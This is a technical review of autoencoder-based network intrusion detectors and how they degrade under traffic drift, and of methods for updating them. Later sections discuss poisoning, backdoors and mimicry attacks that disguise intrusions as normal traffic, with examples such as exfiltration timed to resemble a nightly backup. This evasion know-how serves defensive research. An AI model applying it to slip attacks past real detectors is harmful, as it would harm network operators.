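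These are the AUCs, as percentages, for those two models and four others. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to one point and scores each record by its distance from that point. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and COPOD scores how extreme a record's values are. For comparison, Dragoi and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier, on labelled attacks.

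| Model | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| Autoencoder, without binning | 89.6 | 86.8 | 30.8 |
| Masked language model | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| One-class SVM | 76.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
| COPOD | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| XGBoost, with attack labels | 99.8 | 98.6 | 38.7 |

An AUC of 20.0 means that an attack scores higher than a normal record in only one pair out of five, where chance would give an AUC of 50. An analyst who works down the list from the highest score therefore reaches most of the attacks last. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 80 for 2014–2015 but lower it to 19 for 2006–2010, and an operator without labels would not know when to reverse it. None of the eleven detectors was clearly better than chance in the last two years.

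The averages make the decline look steadier than it was. On the full yearly data, the masked model scored 90.8 in 2011, 90.4 in 2012 and 86.7 in 2013, then 24.1 in 2014 and 38.8 in 2015. A yearly check with labelled data would have given little warning in 2013. The model scored slightly higher in 2011–2013 than in the training years, because it had done poorly on some of the early attacks. Dragoi and colleagues point out that it got worse at identifying normal records over the same period, although their measure also depends on the share of normal records in each year.

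Preprocessing caused much of the autoencoder's low AUC in 2011–2013. Its AUC for those years was 44.1 when Dragoi and colleagues binned the three features and 86.8 when they left them as ordinary numbers. They had binned the features because the language model needs a fixed vocabulary, and applied the same bins to every method to keep the comparison fair. The 44.1 is therefore poor evidence of how autoencoders perform over time in general. Without binning, the autoencoder still failed in 2014–2015, with an AUC of 30.8.

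### Why the ranking reversed

Dragoi and colleagues compared whole years of traffic with a technique based on optimal transport, which measures how much one would have to move the records of one year to turn them into those of another. They found that normal traffic from 2014–2015 was far from the normal traffic used in training, while attacks from those years were close to it. Together these are the two changes that drove the AUC below 0.5 in the bell-curve example, where normal errors rose and attack errors fell.

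They suggest that one root cause was a jump in DNS traffic, the lookups that translate website names into addresses, from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Service type and the number of bytes sent were the two features whose distributions differed most between 2014–2015 and the other years. Han and colleagues, who studied the same dataset, found abrupt changes in normal traffic in 2011 and 2014. Flows that use UDP, the protocol that usually carries DNS lookups, made up about 1% of the total in 2006–2010, under 0.2% in 2011–2013 and over 85% in 2014–2015. The two groups probably observed the same change in 2014.

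*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (2023) instead attributes the reversed rankings to attackers deliberately making their traffic resemble normal traffic to get past firewalls. This is hard to confirm from the data, because attacks may come to resemble old normal traffic without anyone intending it. Attackers in 2014 were not trying to fool the autoencoders in this experiment, which researchers trained years later. Deliberate imitation also would not by itself explain why normal traffic moved so far from its earlier pattern.

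The autoencoder did worse than most methods, but much of the failure comes from the features and the passage of time, because supervised classifiers also did badly. XGBoost was trained on labelled attacks and still fell from 99.8 to 38.7, and the best of the six supervised methods reached only 55.9 in 2014–2015. If late attacks have the feature values of early normal traffic, any model that learned from the early years is likely to misjudge them.

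More training data did not help either. Dragoi and colleagues trained the masked model on 2006 and 2007, then on successively longer periods up to 2010. The model trained on all five years had an average AUC of 62.7 over the five test years, compared with 71.3 for the model trained only on the first two. The two-year model did better in every test year except 2011. One possible reason is that a model trained on more varied normal traffic also predicts more of the late attacks well, but the experiment did not test this.

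Dragoi and colleagues compared this way of training with two others. Fine-tuning continues to train the existing model on each new year. In distillation, a fresh model trains on each new year's records and also learns to match the previous model's predictions, which preserves some of what the previous model had learned. With data up to 2010, distillation averaged 66.1 over the test years, against 62.7 for both ordinary training and fine-tuning, which is the gain of about 3 points that they report. The distilled model still scored only 23.1 and 39.7 on the last two years. The distilled model trained up to 2007 averaged 75.4, so stopping there would have helped more, but an operator in 2010 could not have known that.

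### How far the Kyoto result reaches

About 89.5% of the records in the Kyoto collection are attacks, whereas most traffic on an ordinary network is normal. The high share of attacks does not explain the autoencoder's low AUC for 2014–2015, because AUC does not depend on that share. The 2023 study confirmed this by retesting the benchmark with attacks making up between 1% and 20% of the test data. The AUC for those years was 18.6 or 18.7 throughout.

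A more serious limit is that the normal traffic comes mainly from one server. A change to that server can replace most of the normal traffic, which may be why the 2014 change was so abrupt. On an office network with thousands of machines, it would barely affect the overall pattern. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that the normal traffic covers few kinds of behaviour and that the labels come from existing security software and rules, which may have missed attacks.

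The features are also coarse. The benchmark uses 14 summary features per connection, whereas Kitsune computes 115 features per packet, and different activities can produce identical summaries. The masked model had about 340,000 parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and Dragoi and colleagues used basic settings for all the detectors. Larger models or richer features might degrade less over time, but the benchmark provides no evidence of this. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) used the benchmark's preprocessing for part of its own Kyoto data, so some of the original choices may affect later results.

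The 2023 study also reports the best results on the late years. The two versions of its detector reached AUCs of 59–63 for 2014–2015, while every other method in the comparison stayed below 50. They treat each training year as a separate task, in which records from other years can serve as anomalies, and rescale each incoming batch by its own mean and spread. A shift that affects all the traffic in a batch therefore largely cancels out. The rescaling assumes that most of each batch is normal, which would not hold during a large flood, and these AUCs are still far too low for a working detector.

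There is less evidence from other networks, but it supports the same conclusion. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (2025) uses real traffic from an internet backbone. It describes a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, as unsuitable under drift because its performance dropped so much when it was trained on earlier years and tested on 2021. A neural network's performance dropped less but was lower to begin with. Both models learned from labelled attacks.

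### Ordinary disturbances on a factory network

Normal traffic can drift over years, but it can also change for a few seconds while a device reconnects. Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026) studied these short changes in *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection*, using a test version of a private 5G network, the kind of mobile network a factory runs for its own machines. The machines exchanged encrypted messages over OPC UA, a common industrial protocol. Because encryption hides the content, the detectors used statistics on the size, timing and direction of traffic in each five-second window.

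Ha and colleagues made 90 ten-minute recordings of ordinary operation and 120 of attacks, and split both sets into training, validation and test recordings. Another 40 recordings, used only for testing, contained legitimate interruptions, in which a device re-registered with the network or its data session was reset or paused. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary validation windows raised an alarm.

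Depending on the model, the false positive rate was between 3.53% and 4.88% in ordinary operation and between 8.02% and 9.15% in the recordings with interruptions. A ten-minute recording has 120 windows, so false alarms rose from about five to about ten per recording. Each recording with interruptions contained two, separated by quiet periods, so the rate around the interruptions was probably higher than these averages. A factory where devices seldom reconnect would see a smaller rise overall.

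The four models (logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and XGBoost) learned from labelled attacks and do not score traffic by reconstruction error, although the paper calls their outputs anomaly scores. The rise was similar in all four, which Ha and colleagues take as a sign that it does not depend on the type of model. But all four used the same features, which may explain the similarity. An autoencoder given those features would probably raise false alarms as well, and perhaps more of them, since it would have no attack examples from which to learn which deviations matter.

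A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more attacks. Even at the existing threshold, the best model caught fewer than half of the malicious windows for the weakest versions of three of the four attacks, which produced traffic closest to normal. Ha and colleagues propose using the network's signalling records instead. In the four recordings they examined in detail, scores often rose during or shortly after a burst of signalling as a device reconnected, so a detector with access to those records could take the reconnection into account before raising an alarm. Some false alarms occurred when there was no signalling, and the records would not help with those.

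## Can the detector be updated without learning the attacks?

When normal traffic changes, the operator can retrain the autoencoder on recent traffic, but has to decide which of that traffic is normal. The reconstruction error isn't enough to decide this, because a high error may come from a new video service or from an intruder. If the operator retrains on everything, the model learns to reconstruct any attacks in the data, and their scores may fall below the threshold. If the operator retrains only on flows with low scores, the model never learns the new service, because its flows score high.

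*Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Valjic, 2018) describes how mistakes build up when a detector retrains on its own classifications. In each round, the detector classifies new traffic, adds some of the flows it classified as normal to its training data, and retrains. A false alarm keeps a useful new example of normal traffic out of the training data, while a missed attack goes in and makes the next model more likely to miss that kind of attack.

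An analyst can break this loop by labelling flows manually, but nobody can label a million flows a day. The published methods differ mainly in which flows a person has to look at.

### How Mateen works

*Mateen* (Alotaibi and Maffeis, 2024) is the most fully tested method for updating autoencoders. It processes traffic in batches of 50,000 flows. While a batch fills, the current autoencoder scores each flow and raises alarms as usual. When the batch is full, the software checks whether the traffic has changed.

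Mateen checks whether traffic has changed by comparing the reconstruction errors in a batch of flows with those of the 50,000 most recent flows in the training data, all presumed normal. For each error value r, it computes the share of flows in each set with an error of at most r. The largest difference between the two shares, over all values of r, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, Mateen treats the traffic as changed.

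Alotaibi and Maffeis chose this test because it reacts weakly to a few extreme values, and rare attacks usually have extreme errors. But with 50,000 flows on each side, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points is enough for the test to report a change. If attacks make up 1% of a batch and all have higher errors than the normal flows, the test will report a change even though normal traffic is the same as before. Alotaibi and Maffeis's label counts for two datasets equal the number of batches times the labels per batch, so the test seems to have reported a change every time and saved no labelling.

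Mateen next picks the flows for an analyst to label. It sorts the batch by error, cuts the sorted list into small groups and takes some flows from every group. Within a group, it favours flows that resemble many others and flows whose errors are distributed unusually across the features. At the standard rate of 1%, the analyst gets 500 flows per batch. When Alotaibi and Maffeis instead chose the flows with the highest errors, most were attacks, which left few normal flows to learn from. The AUC on CIC-IDS2017 was 79.3%, compared with 96.8% for Mateen's selection.

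If the current model's F1 score on the 500 labelled flows is above 99%, nothing changes. Otherwise Mateen discards the attacks and uses the normal flows to update two kinds of model:

- The incremental model trains on all the normal data collected so far plus the new flows. It keeps its knowledge of old traffic but changes slowly, since a few hundred flows count for little among hundreds of thousands.
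- A temporary model starts as a copy of the previous incremental model and trains on the new normal flows alone. It adapts quickly, and starting from a copy spares it from learning everything from a few hundred examples.

The model with the highest F1 score on the labelled flows then scores the next batch. No model trains on flows that the analyst labelled as attacks, but those labels affect which model runs next.

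Each update adds a temporary model, so Mateen prunes the collection when it reaches a size limit. It keeps the incremental model and the newest temporary one, drops older models whose F1 score is more than 10% below the best, and merges the rest by averaging their weights. Merging did not hurt detection in the tests.

### Mateen against three alternatives

Alotaibi and Maffeis compared Mateen with an autoencoder that they never updated and with two earlier systems, OWAD and INSOMNIA. OWAD, designed by Han and colleagues, also updates an autoencoder with labelled normal flows. It keeps a fixed number of training flows in memory, replaces outdated ones with new ones, and protects the model parameters that matter most for the old traffic. INSOMNIA is a classifier trained on both normal traffic and attacks. It updates after every batch, using labels for the flows it classified with the least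 confidence. All three updating systems could use 500 labels per batch, and the autoencoders' threshold was the 95th percentile.

The F1 scores in *Mateen* appear to measure how well each system recognises normal traffic, whereas an F1 score in intrusion detection usually refers to attacks. Alotaibi and Maffeis also give the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so one can calculate the score for attacks by doubling that average and subtracting the reported score. All figures are percentages.

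| Data | Detector | F1 as reported | F1 for attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Never updated | 88.1 | 73.0 | 94.6 |
| | INSOMNIA | 78.5 | 21.5 | 49.8 |
| | OWAD | 85.1 | 58.1 | 94.4 |
| | Mateen | 92.2 | 84.7 | 96.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Never updated | 94.7 | 62.6 | 93.8 |
| | INSOMNIA | 96.9 | 72.2 | 78.3 |
| | OWAD | 85.0 | 27.5 | 92.0 |
| | Mateen | 97.0 | 85.6 | 98.2 |
| Kitsune recordings | Never updated | 24.5 | 30.9 | 64.0 |
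| | INSOMNIA | 87.2 | 15.5 | 47.3 |
| | OWAD | 91.3 | 43.1 | 71.0 |
| | Mateen | 97.1 | 86.1 | 72.2 |

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a larger successor to CIC-IDS2017, and in this comparison every batch had the same share of attacks. Normal traffic changed only gradually in both datasets, and OWAD did worse than a model that was never updated. Alotaibi and Maffeis suggest that OWAD discarded old flows that were still typical. On CIC-IDS2017, OWAD's AUC was almost the same as the fixed model's, so it ranked flows about as well, and much of the drop in performance probably came from where its threshold was set. In their own tests on other data, Han and colleagues found that OWAD adapted better than earlier methods and needed less labelling.

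INSOMNIA's performance depends on the attacks it was trained on. It did fairly well on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the training data contained password guessing against file servers and the test data contained password guessing against websites. On CIC-IDS2017, the later attacks were quite different from the earlier ones, and its AUC was no better than chance.

The largest gap is on the Kitsune recordings, where the reported F1 score was 24.5 for the fixed model and 97.1 for Mateen. The published scores imply that the fixed model raised alarms on about 85% of normal traffic. But Mateen's AUC there was only 72.2, not much above OWAD's. The AUC is undefined for a batch that lacks either normal traffic or attacks, and only two of the 107 batches contained both, so this figure is an average over two batches and is weak evidence either way. When Alotaibi and Maffeis rearranged the test data to spread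 the attacks evenly, the AUC was 94.8 for Mateen, 80.0 for OWAD and 72.6 for the fixed model. The rearrangement can put attacks from one recording beside normal traffic from another, which may make them easier or harder to tell apart than on one network.

A more basic problem with calling this drift is that each of the nine Kitsune recordings has its own environment, as Alotaibi and Maffeis note. They trained on one recording and tested on the other eight, so the fixed model failed partly because it was moved to a different environment. Few operators will see their traffic replaced completely eight times in a row.

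When Alotaibi and Maffeis removed parts of Mateen, they found that its complexity helped only with these abrupt changes. On CIC-IDS2017, the incremental model alone did as well as the full system, with a reported F1 score of 92.7 and an AUC of 96.7. On the rearranged Kitsune data, the incremental model's AUC was 73.9, hardly better than never updating, and the temporary models alone reached 78.3.

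Jansen (2024), in *Implementing continual learning in autoencoders for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried a simpler update that mixes stored old flows into each round of training. It did not improve the AUC on CIC-IDS2017 or on real traffic from clients of the security company Northwave. On the Kyoto data, where normal traffic had changed far more, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but even then many attacks would still rank below normal traffic.

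### Late labels and wrong labels

In the main tests, the correct labels arrived as soon as a batch was full. Alotaibi and Maffeis then delayed each update by 1, 5 or 10 batches, during which the old model kept running, and halved the labelling to 250 flows per update. Mateen's AUC declined as the delay grew, but it stayed above those of OWAD and the fixed model on both CIC-IDS2017 and the rearranged Kitsune data. Longer delays also meant fewer updates and fewer labels (the total on CIC-IDS2017 fell from 7,250 to 750), so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from late labels and how much from having fewer of them. OWAD improved with delay on CIC-IDS2017, which fits the suggestion that its updates were discarding useful data.

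When 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels were reversed at random to imitate analysts' mistakes, Mateen got gradually worse on CIC-IDS2017 but still outperformed the fixed model, even at 50%. The result at 50% is surprising because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Half of the sampled attacks and half of the sampled normal flows were then labelled normal, so the training data contained the same proportion of attacks as the sample. The autoencoder evidently gained more from seeing recent normal traffic than it lost from those attacks. OWAD's performance on the same dataset fell much more than Mateen's.

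Random mistakes are a milder test than the repeated mistakes a real analyst is more likely to make, such as accepting every connection from a server that an intruder controls. Repeated mistakes would put many examples of one attack in the training data, and the model could learn to reconstruct that attack well.

### When the attacker supplies the training data

In poisoning, an attacker deliberately gets attack traffic into the training data. Training on that traffic lowers its anomaly scores. If the operator also recomputes the threshold as a percentile of the same data, any errors that remain high can raise the threshold.

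Detectors based on principal component analysis are especially vulnerable to extreme points in their training data, because variance squares each point's distance from the mean. A point forty times as far from the mean as a typical one counts as much as 1,600 typical points. The very large event on the Geant network shifted the normal space this way by accident.

Madani and Valjic tested whether an autoencoder tolerates contaminated training data better than a classifier based on principal components. They trained the autoencoder on 812,814 normal records from NSL-KDD and evaluated it on 29,378 attacks and 47,911 normal records. As repeated retraining contaminated the training data, the autoencoder's recall fell less. However, the contamination in their framework comes from attacks that the detector happened to miss, and they assume that normal traffic drifts slowly. An attacker who chooses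 traffic with the detector in mind could do more damage.

Rubinstein and others proposed an early defence, ANTIDOTE, in 2009. Madani and Valjic describe it as a set of feature transformations that make the principal component method less sensitive to noise in the training data. This type of defence limits how far unusual flows can shift the model, but it is less effective when each poisoned flow looks ordinary on its own.

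In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in a million. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model accept traffic with a particular trigger. The detectors performed almost normally on clean traffic, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors. As a defence, Spelter and colleagues look for the features the trigger relies on and compare the model's behaviour with that of a distilled baseline. An operator can then clean the training data or remove the neurons responsible. They studied flow-based detectors in general, so the amount of poisoned data needed against an autoencoder may be different.

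A drift detector may miss poisoning, even though poisoning, like drift, changes the data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested this on models that learn continuously from the traffic of household and industrial devices. When the attack reversed labels, none of the drift alarms coincided with an altered sample, and when it added noise, a few did. Matching alarms to individual samples is a strict criterion, because a drift detector may need several errors before it reacts. Still, an operator could not have used those alarms to find the altered samples.

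Attackers can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*) studied evasion and poisoning against malware classifiers paired with drift detectors. Attacks designed for the classifier worked differently against the drift detector, because it has a different purpose and construction. Testing the classifier alone therefore doesn't reliably show how the pair will behave. The study used malware files rather than network traffic, but Mateen and OWAD also pair a detector with a test for change.

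Mateen's sampling gives some protection against poisoning, since 99% of the traffic never enters the training data and a person has approved the rest. Alotaibi and Maffeis acknowledge that an attacker could craft samples to deceive the analysts, and they leave tests of deliberate poisoning to future work. They warn against replacing the analysts with estimated labels, because training on unchecked estimates can lead to self-poisoning.

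### Accumulating errors over time

Another approach is to leave the model alone and change the rule that turns scores into alarms. One flow with a high error may be a harmless oddity, while twenty in a row suggest that something has changed. In *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026), Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos keep a running total W of how far recent errors depart from normal:

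W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + (e(t) − μ)² − σ² − c)

Here e(t) is the reconstruction error at step t, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the errors on normal traffic. The constant c makes W drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a limit h. Before computing W, the software caps each error at the 95th percentile of normal errors, so that a single enormous error can't cause an alarm.

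Suppose that normal errors have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the cap is 3, c is 1 and h is 40. A normal flow adds 0 − 1 = −1 on average, so the total stays near zero. An attack flow with an error at or above the cap adds (3 − 1)² − 1 − 1 = 2. Normal flows soon cancel the effect of one such flow, but twenty in succession bring the total to 40 and raise an alarm.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 1,000 simulated sequences, each with 50 steps of normal traffic followed by 150 steps of an attack. The detector raised an alarm too early in 1.2% of the sequences, missed no attacks, and took 18.5 steps on average to react. When they replaced reconstruction error with each flow's distance from the average, the same procedure missed 99% of the attacks, or 33% if the distance accounted for correlations between features.

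The attack flows in these sequences arrived without interruption, whereas on a real network they are scattered among other people's traffic. In the worked example, the total rises on average only if more than a third of the flows are attacks, so a detector that kept one total for a whole office would miss an intruder who sent only a small share of the flows. A related test on traffic from single devices is more encouraging. The detector had to decide whether a sequence came from an authorised device or from a different one posing as it, and it was wrong about 1% of the time in each direction.

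The method reacts to small lasting changes, including those in normal traffic, so it has no protection against benign drift, and the experiments did not include any. The method's mathematical guarantee on the time between false alarms assumes that normal errors keep the mean and variance they had in training. If a software update raised the mean from 1 to 2.2 in the example, the total would grow by 0.44 per flow, and the detector would raise an alarm after about 90 harmless flows.

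It can also miss attacks that the model reconstructs unusually well, because, as Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos note, their statistic cannot detect an attack that lowers the average error. In the example, each flow with zero error adds (0 − 1)² − 1 − 1 = −1, so the total stays at zero throughout a run of such flows. The statistic could therefore miss attacks like the late ones in the Kyoto data, which scored lower than normal traffic.

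### Rules that grow with operators' corrections

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the autoencoder but drops reconstruction error as a score. For each normal flow, the network outputs a lower and an upper bound for every feature that matters, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes. These bounds form a box around the flow. The detector accepts a new flow if it lies in at least one box for the server it is contacting, and otherwise raises an alarm. Software converts the boxes into Suricata rules, which an analyst can read, edit or delete.

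Boxes are bounded, so they avoid one weakness of reconstruction error. The autoencoder on the diagonal reconstructed the flow (100, 100) perfectly, but that flow would lie outside any box drawn around values between 0 and 2.

Analysts supply the corrections when they investigate alarms and confirm which were false. When the false positive rate for a server exceeds 1%, IDSForge retrains on those false alarms together with artificial normal flows drawn from the existing boxes, then adds the resulting boxes to the old ones. The operator doesn't have to store past traffic, and Fu and colleagues prove that the detector still accepts every flow it accepted before an update.

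That guarantee also means that if an analyst mistakes an attack for a false alarm, the new box that admits the attack stays until someone removes it by hand. Boxes for services that no longer exist stay as well. Fu and colleagues write that the method relies on trusted analysts and leave protection against manipulated feedback to future work.

The researchers updated IDSForge on CIC-IDS2017 at the end of each day with traffic known to be normal, rather than when false alarms passed 1%. Its F1 score on attacks from the whole week was 97.6% after training on Monday's normal traffic and 99.7% after five days. This shows that the model can learn from clean new data, but the method of obtaining that data on a working network remains untested. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the software on Tuesday's traffic and tested it on later days. Precision fell by 19 points when the software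 updated only the rules and did not retrain the model behind them.

### What updating costs in analysts' time

On CIC-IDS2017, Mateen with 250 labels per batch needed 7,250 labels for three days of traffic from a simulated office of 25 users. If each label takes a minute, which is a guess, that is 121 hours of work, or five analysts working full time for those three days. A network with a million flows a day would produce 20 batches and need 10,000 labels a day at the standard rate of 500 per batch, which would take about 167 hours. OWAD and INSOMNIA had the same allowance per batch in the comparison, so they would not need fewer labels unless OWAD's test for change detected fewer changes.

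The delayed version of Mateen is closer to what an office could manage. With an update that takes ten batches, the same network would need about 500 labels a day, or a little over eight hours of work. Alotaibi and Maffeis acknowledge that labelling can become too expensive on networks that change often, which need it most.

IDSForge needs no labels beyond those analysts already produce when they investigate alarms, but they would have many alarms to investigate. On CIC-IDS2017 it wrongly flagged 0.34% of normal flows. At that rate, the million-flow network with 100 attacks would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day and 100 real ones. If the 1% threshold for an update refers to all normal traffic, analysts would face 10,000 false alarms a day before the software updated. Nobody reviews the flows that raise no alarm, so analysts' corrections can reduce false alarms but cannot reveal a missed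 attack.

Accumulating errors requires no labels. If the method's rate of early alarms, 1.2% per 50 normal flows, held on the same network, it would raise about 240 false alarms a day, which would take four hours to check at a minute each. But each alarm refers to a run of flows, and the analyst has to work out which of them caused it. When the cause is a lasting change in normal traffic, the alarms will continue until the operator retrains the model, which requires someone to label traffic.

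## Can an attack be disguised as normal traffic?

Most of the attackers described so far ignored the detector. An intruder who suspects a detector is running can try mimicry, which means making attack traffic match normal traffic on the properties the detector measures, so that it scores low. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an advanced adversary may try to deceive Kitsune in a similar way. An adaptive attacker knows something about the detector and its defences and adjusts to them.

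### Why the score invites mimicry

The model scores features computed from packets. If two connections have the same features, any model that uses those features gives them the same score, even if their packets differ.

Suppose a company's file server sends a 2 GB backup to a cloud storage provider every night. An intruder who controls the server sends 2 GB of customer records to another account with the same provider at the same hour. The duration, byte counts and packet sizes are much the same, so the two flows get similar scores. The features do not record whose account received the data, so, as with the login that used a stolen password, a better autoencoder would not help.

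An attack only needs a reconstruction error below the threshold, so it does not have to match normal traffic exactly. The proof about distant points showed that a model can reconstruct some traffic well even if nothing like it appeared in training. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets attacks with larger errors go undetected.

### What holds an attacker back

Attack traffic still has to achieve the attacker's goal, and mimicking normal traffic makes that slower. If a laptop normally uploads 200 MB a day, an intruder who wants to copy 50 GB from it without exceeding that volume needs 250 days. A flood is even harder to disguise, because any feature that measures the total traffic to the server will reveal it.

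Attackers also control only part of what a detector measures. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) treats 42 flow features as changeable, including the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, but keeps fixed the features that depend on the victim's replies or the protocol's rules. This division suits an outsider probing a server, but it suits malware that reports to its owner's server less well, because the attacker then controls both ends of the connection.

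The attacker may not know which features the detector uses. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) assumes an attacker who can change packets but cannot see or edit the features. The altered packets must remain valid and still carry out the attack. Features also change together. For example, one extra packet changes the packet count, the byte count and often the duration and the rate.

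*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) concludes that evasion is still very hard in practice, partly because an attacker would need an insider or would have to query the detector to learn the model's current state. It also finds that published attacks lack a thorough check of whether the altered traffic still does harm. These objections apply most strongly to attacks that use a model's internals to calculate small changes to traffic. Mimicking normal traffic can require less knowledge, because an intruder who can watch the network can see what normal traffic looks like.

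Many experiments don't answer this question because they edit feature values in a table, with no guarantee that any real packets would produce them. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, did this with fifteen classifiers trained on labelled attacks, none of which uses reconstruction error. The attacker prepared the changes on one classifier and had no access to the other fourteen. Adding the altered records to the test set lowered average recall from 0.87 to 0.67. Alatawi then trained a group of models on altered records as well, which cut the average share of altered records that passed as normal from 41% to 3%. The training and test records came from the same eight methods of alteration, so the 3% does not apply to other methods. Alatawi describes the evaluation as a test of features, not of whether an attacker could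 build the packets.

### Tests on altered traffic

In *Realtime Robust Malicious Traffic Detection via Frequency Domain Analysis*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2021) replayed recorded attacks together with traffic from an internet backbone. For seven kinds of attack, they also mixed in harmless traffic as a disguise, assuming an attacker who knows only that some detector exists. With the disguise, Kitsune's AUC fell by up to 35.4%, and that of Whisper, the detector they were proposing, fell by up to 10.5%.

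Whisper uses a Fourier transform to split the sequence of packets in a flow into slow and fast rhythms, then measures how far those rhythms are from clusters learned on normal traffic. Fu, Li and colleagues argue that mixing harmless packets into an attack changes Kitsune's running statistics but leaves much of the attack's ordering visible. They stopped adding harmless traffic at a certain point because the attack was already doing little damage.

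Whisper's features seem to account for part of its advantage. On undisguised attacks, an autoencoder that used them reached an AUC up to 15.7% higher than one that used packet features like Kitsune's, although the autoencoder with Whisper's features did worse than chance on two of the fourteen attacks. The study did not test an attacker who knew about the rhythms and tried to imitate them.

A later comparison was much less favourable to Whisper. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IDSMorph*, disguised attacks by hiding their content, blurring their packet patterns or matching them to normal traffic. They report that F1 scores fell by more than 66 points for a group of sixteen existing detectors, including Kitsune and Whisper, and by less than 2 for their own detector, IDSMorph. The two studies used different disguises and different measures, and some of the drop in F1 may come from thresholds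 that no longer suited the traffic.

IDSMorph, which doesn't use reconstruction error as its score, also checks which machines contact which services, because an attacker can make a single flow look normal without copying that pattern. Suppose malware on an office laptop connects to forty file servers in ten minutes, and each connection looks exactly like everyone else's. The laptop's behaviour is abnormal even though each flow looks normal. IDSMorph therefore compares each flow with other visits to the same service and with visits to similar services on other servers. It also compares the machine that made the connection with other users of that service, and with other machines' behaviour across all services. It raises an alarm if any of these comparisons fails.

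IDSMorph was tested against informed attackers. It lost less than 2 points when the attacker had full knowledge of normal packet patterns, and under 3 points when the attacker also imitated the way legitimate users move between services. Fu, Sun and colleagues say that the simulated imitation still differed from real multi-step use, and that coordinated imitation across services could remove the evidence their detector depends on. Sustained poisoning is another limit, because the detector's model of normal behaviour is the centre of the largest group of similar traffic, and it fails if the attacker's traffic becomes that group.

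The near-perfect scores also depend on tuning. IDSMorph's F1 score was 0.999 at the best value of the setting that decides which flows belong to the same service, but 0.91 and 0.96 at the neighbouring values. An operator without labelled attacks would have trouble finding the best value.

### Hiding part of the input

A different defence keeps reconstruction error but makes the reconstruction harder. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, train a network to restore a whole input from a fragment of it. In training, the software sets a random three quarters of the values to zero, and the network has to return all of the original values, including the missing ones. To score new traffic, the software again hides a random part and computes

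score(x) = (1/M) × Σⱼ (F(x ⊙ r)ⱼ − xⱼ)²

x is the input with M features, and r is the mask, a random list of ones and zeros. ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask erases the matching feature. F is the network, and the sum runs over all the features, including the erased ones.

Suppose a normal flow has the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, and an attack has the values 0.20, 0.95 and 0.10. If an ordinary autoencoder nearly copies its input, returning 0.93 for the attack's second feature and the correct values for the others, the error is 0.02²/3, or about 0.0001. If the second feature is hidden, the network receives the same input for both flows and fills in about 0.50, because that value normally accompanies the other two. The normal flow's error stays near zero, but the attack's rises to 0.45²/3, or about 0.07.

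A single mask may hide the features that show what kind of flow an input is, and then the network can't restore even a normal one. Hashemi and Keller therefore score each input with 100 different masks, divide the scores into five groups of 20, and add up the lowest score from each group. A normal input then needs only one helpful mask per group to get a low score. The same is true of an attack, but in their tests the method detected more attacks with 100 masks than with one.

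The tests used CIC-IDS2017, with Monday's harmless traffic for training and eleven kinds of attack from the rest of the week. One version of the detector worked on packets. It read 29 values, mostly from the packet headers, for each of 20 consecutive packets, which makes 580 features. Another worked on flows. The figures are detection rates averaged over the kinds of attack:

| Detector | Input | Undisguised attacks, 1% false positives | Disguised attacks, 10% false positives |
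|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune with autoencoders | Packets | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture | Packets | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| Hidden input, 100 masks | Packets | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| DAGMM | Flows | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| BiGAN | Flows | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| Hidden input, 100 masks | Flows | 25.5% | 47.0% |

BiGAN is a detector that uses two neural networks trained against each other. The two columns of results are not comparable, because Hashemi and Keller allowed a false positive rate of 10% in the disguised test and 1% in the other. At 1%, the older detectors caught so few attacks that there were almost no detected attacks left to disguise. On the example network with a million flows a day, a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

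In the packet tests, the researchers disguised each attack by altering its first 25,000 packets. This lowered Kitsune's detection rate by about 27 percentage points, to not far above its 10% false positive rate. The hidden-input detector's rate fell by only about 2 points. At the same false positive rate, it was already about 21 points ahead of Kitsune on undisguised attacks, so a good part of its lead on disguised ones comes from better detection in general.

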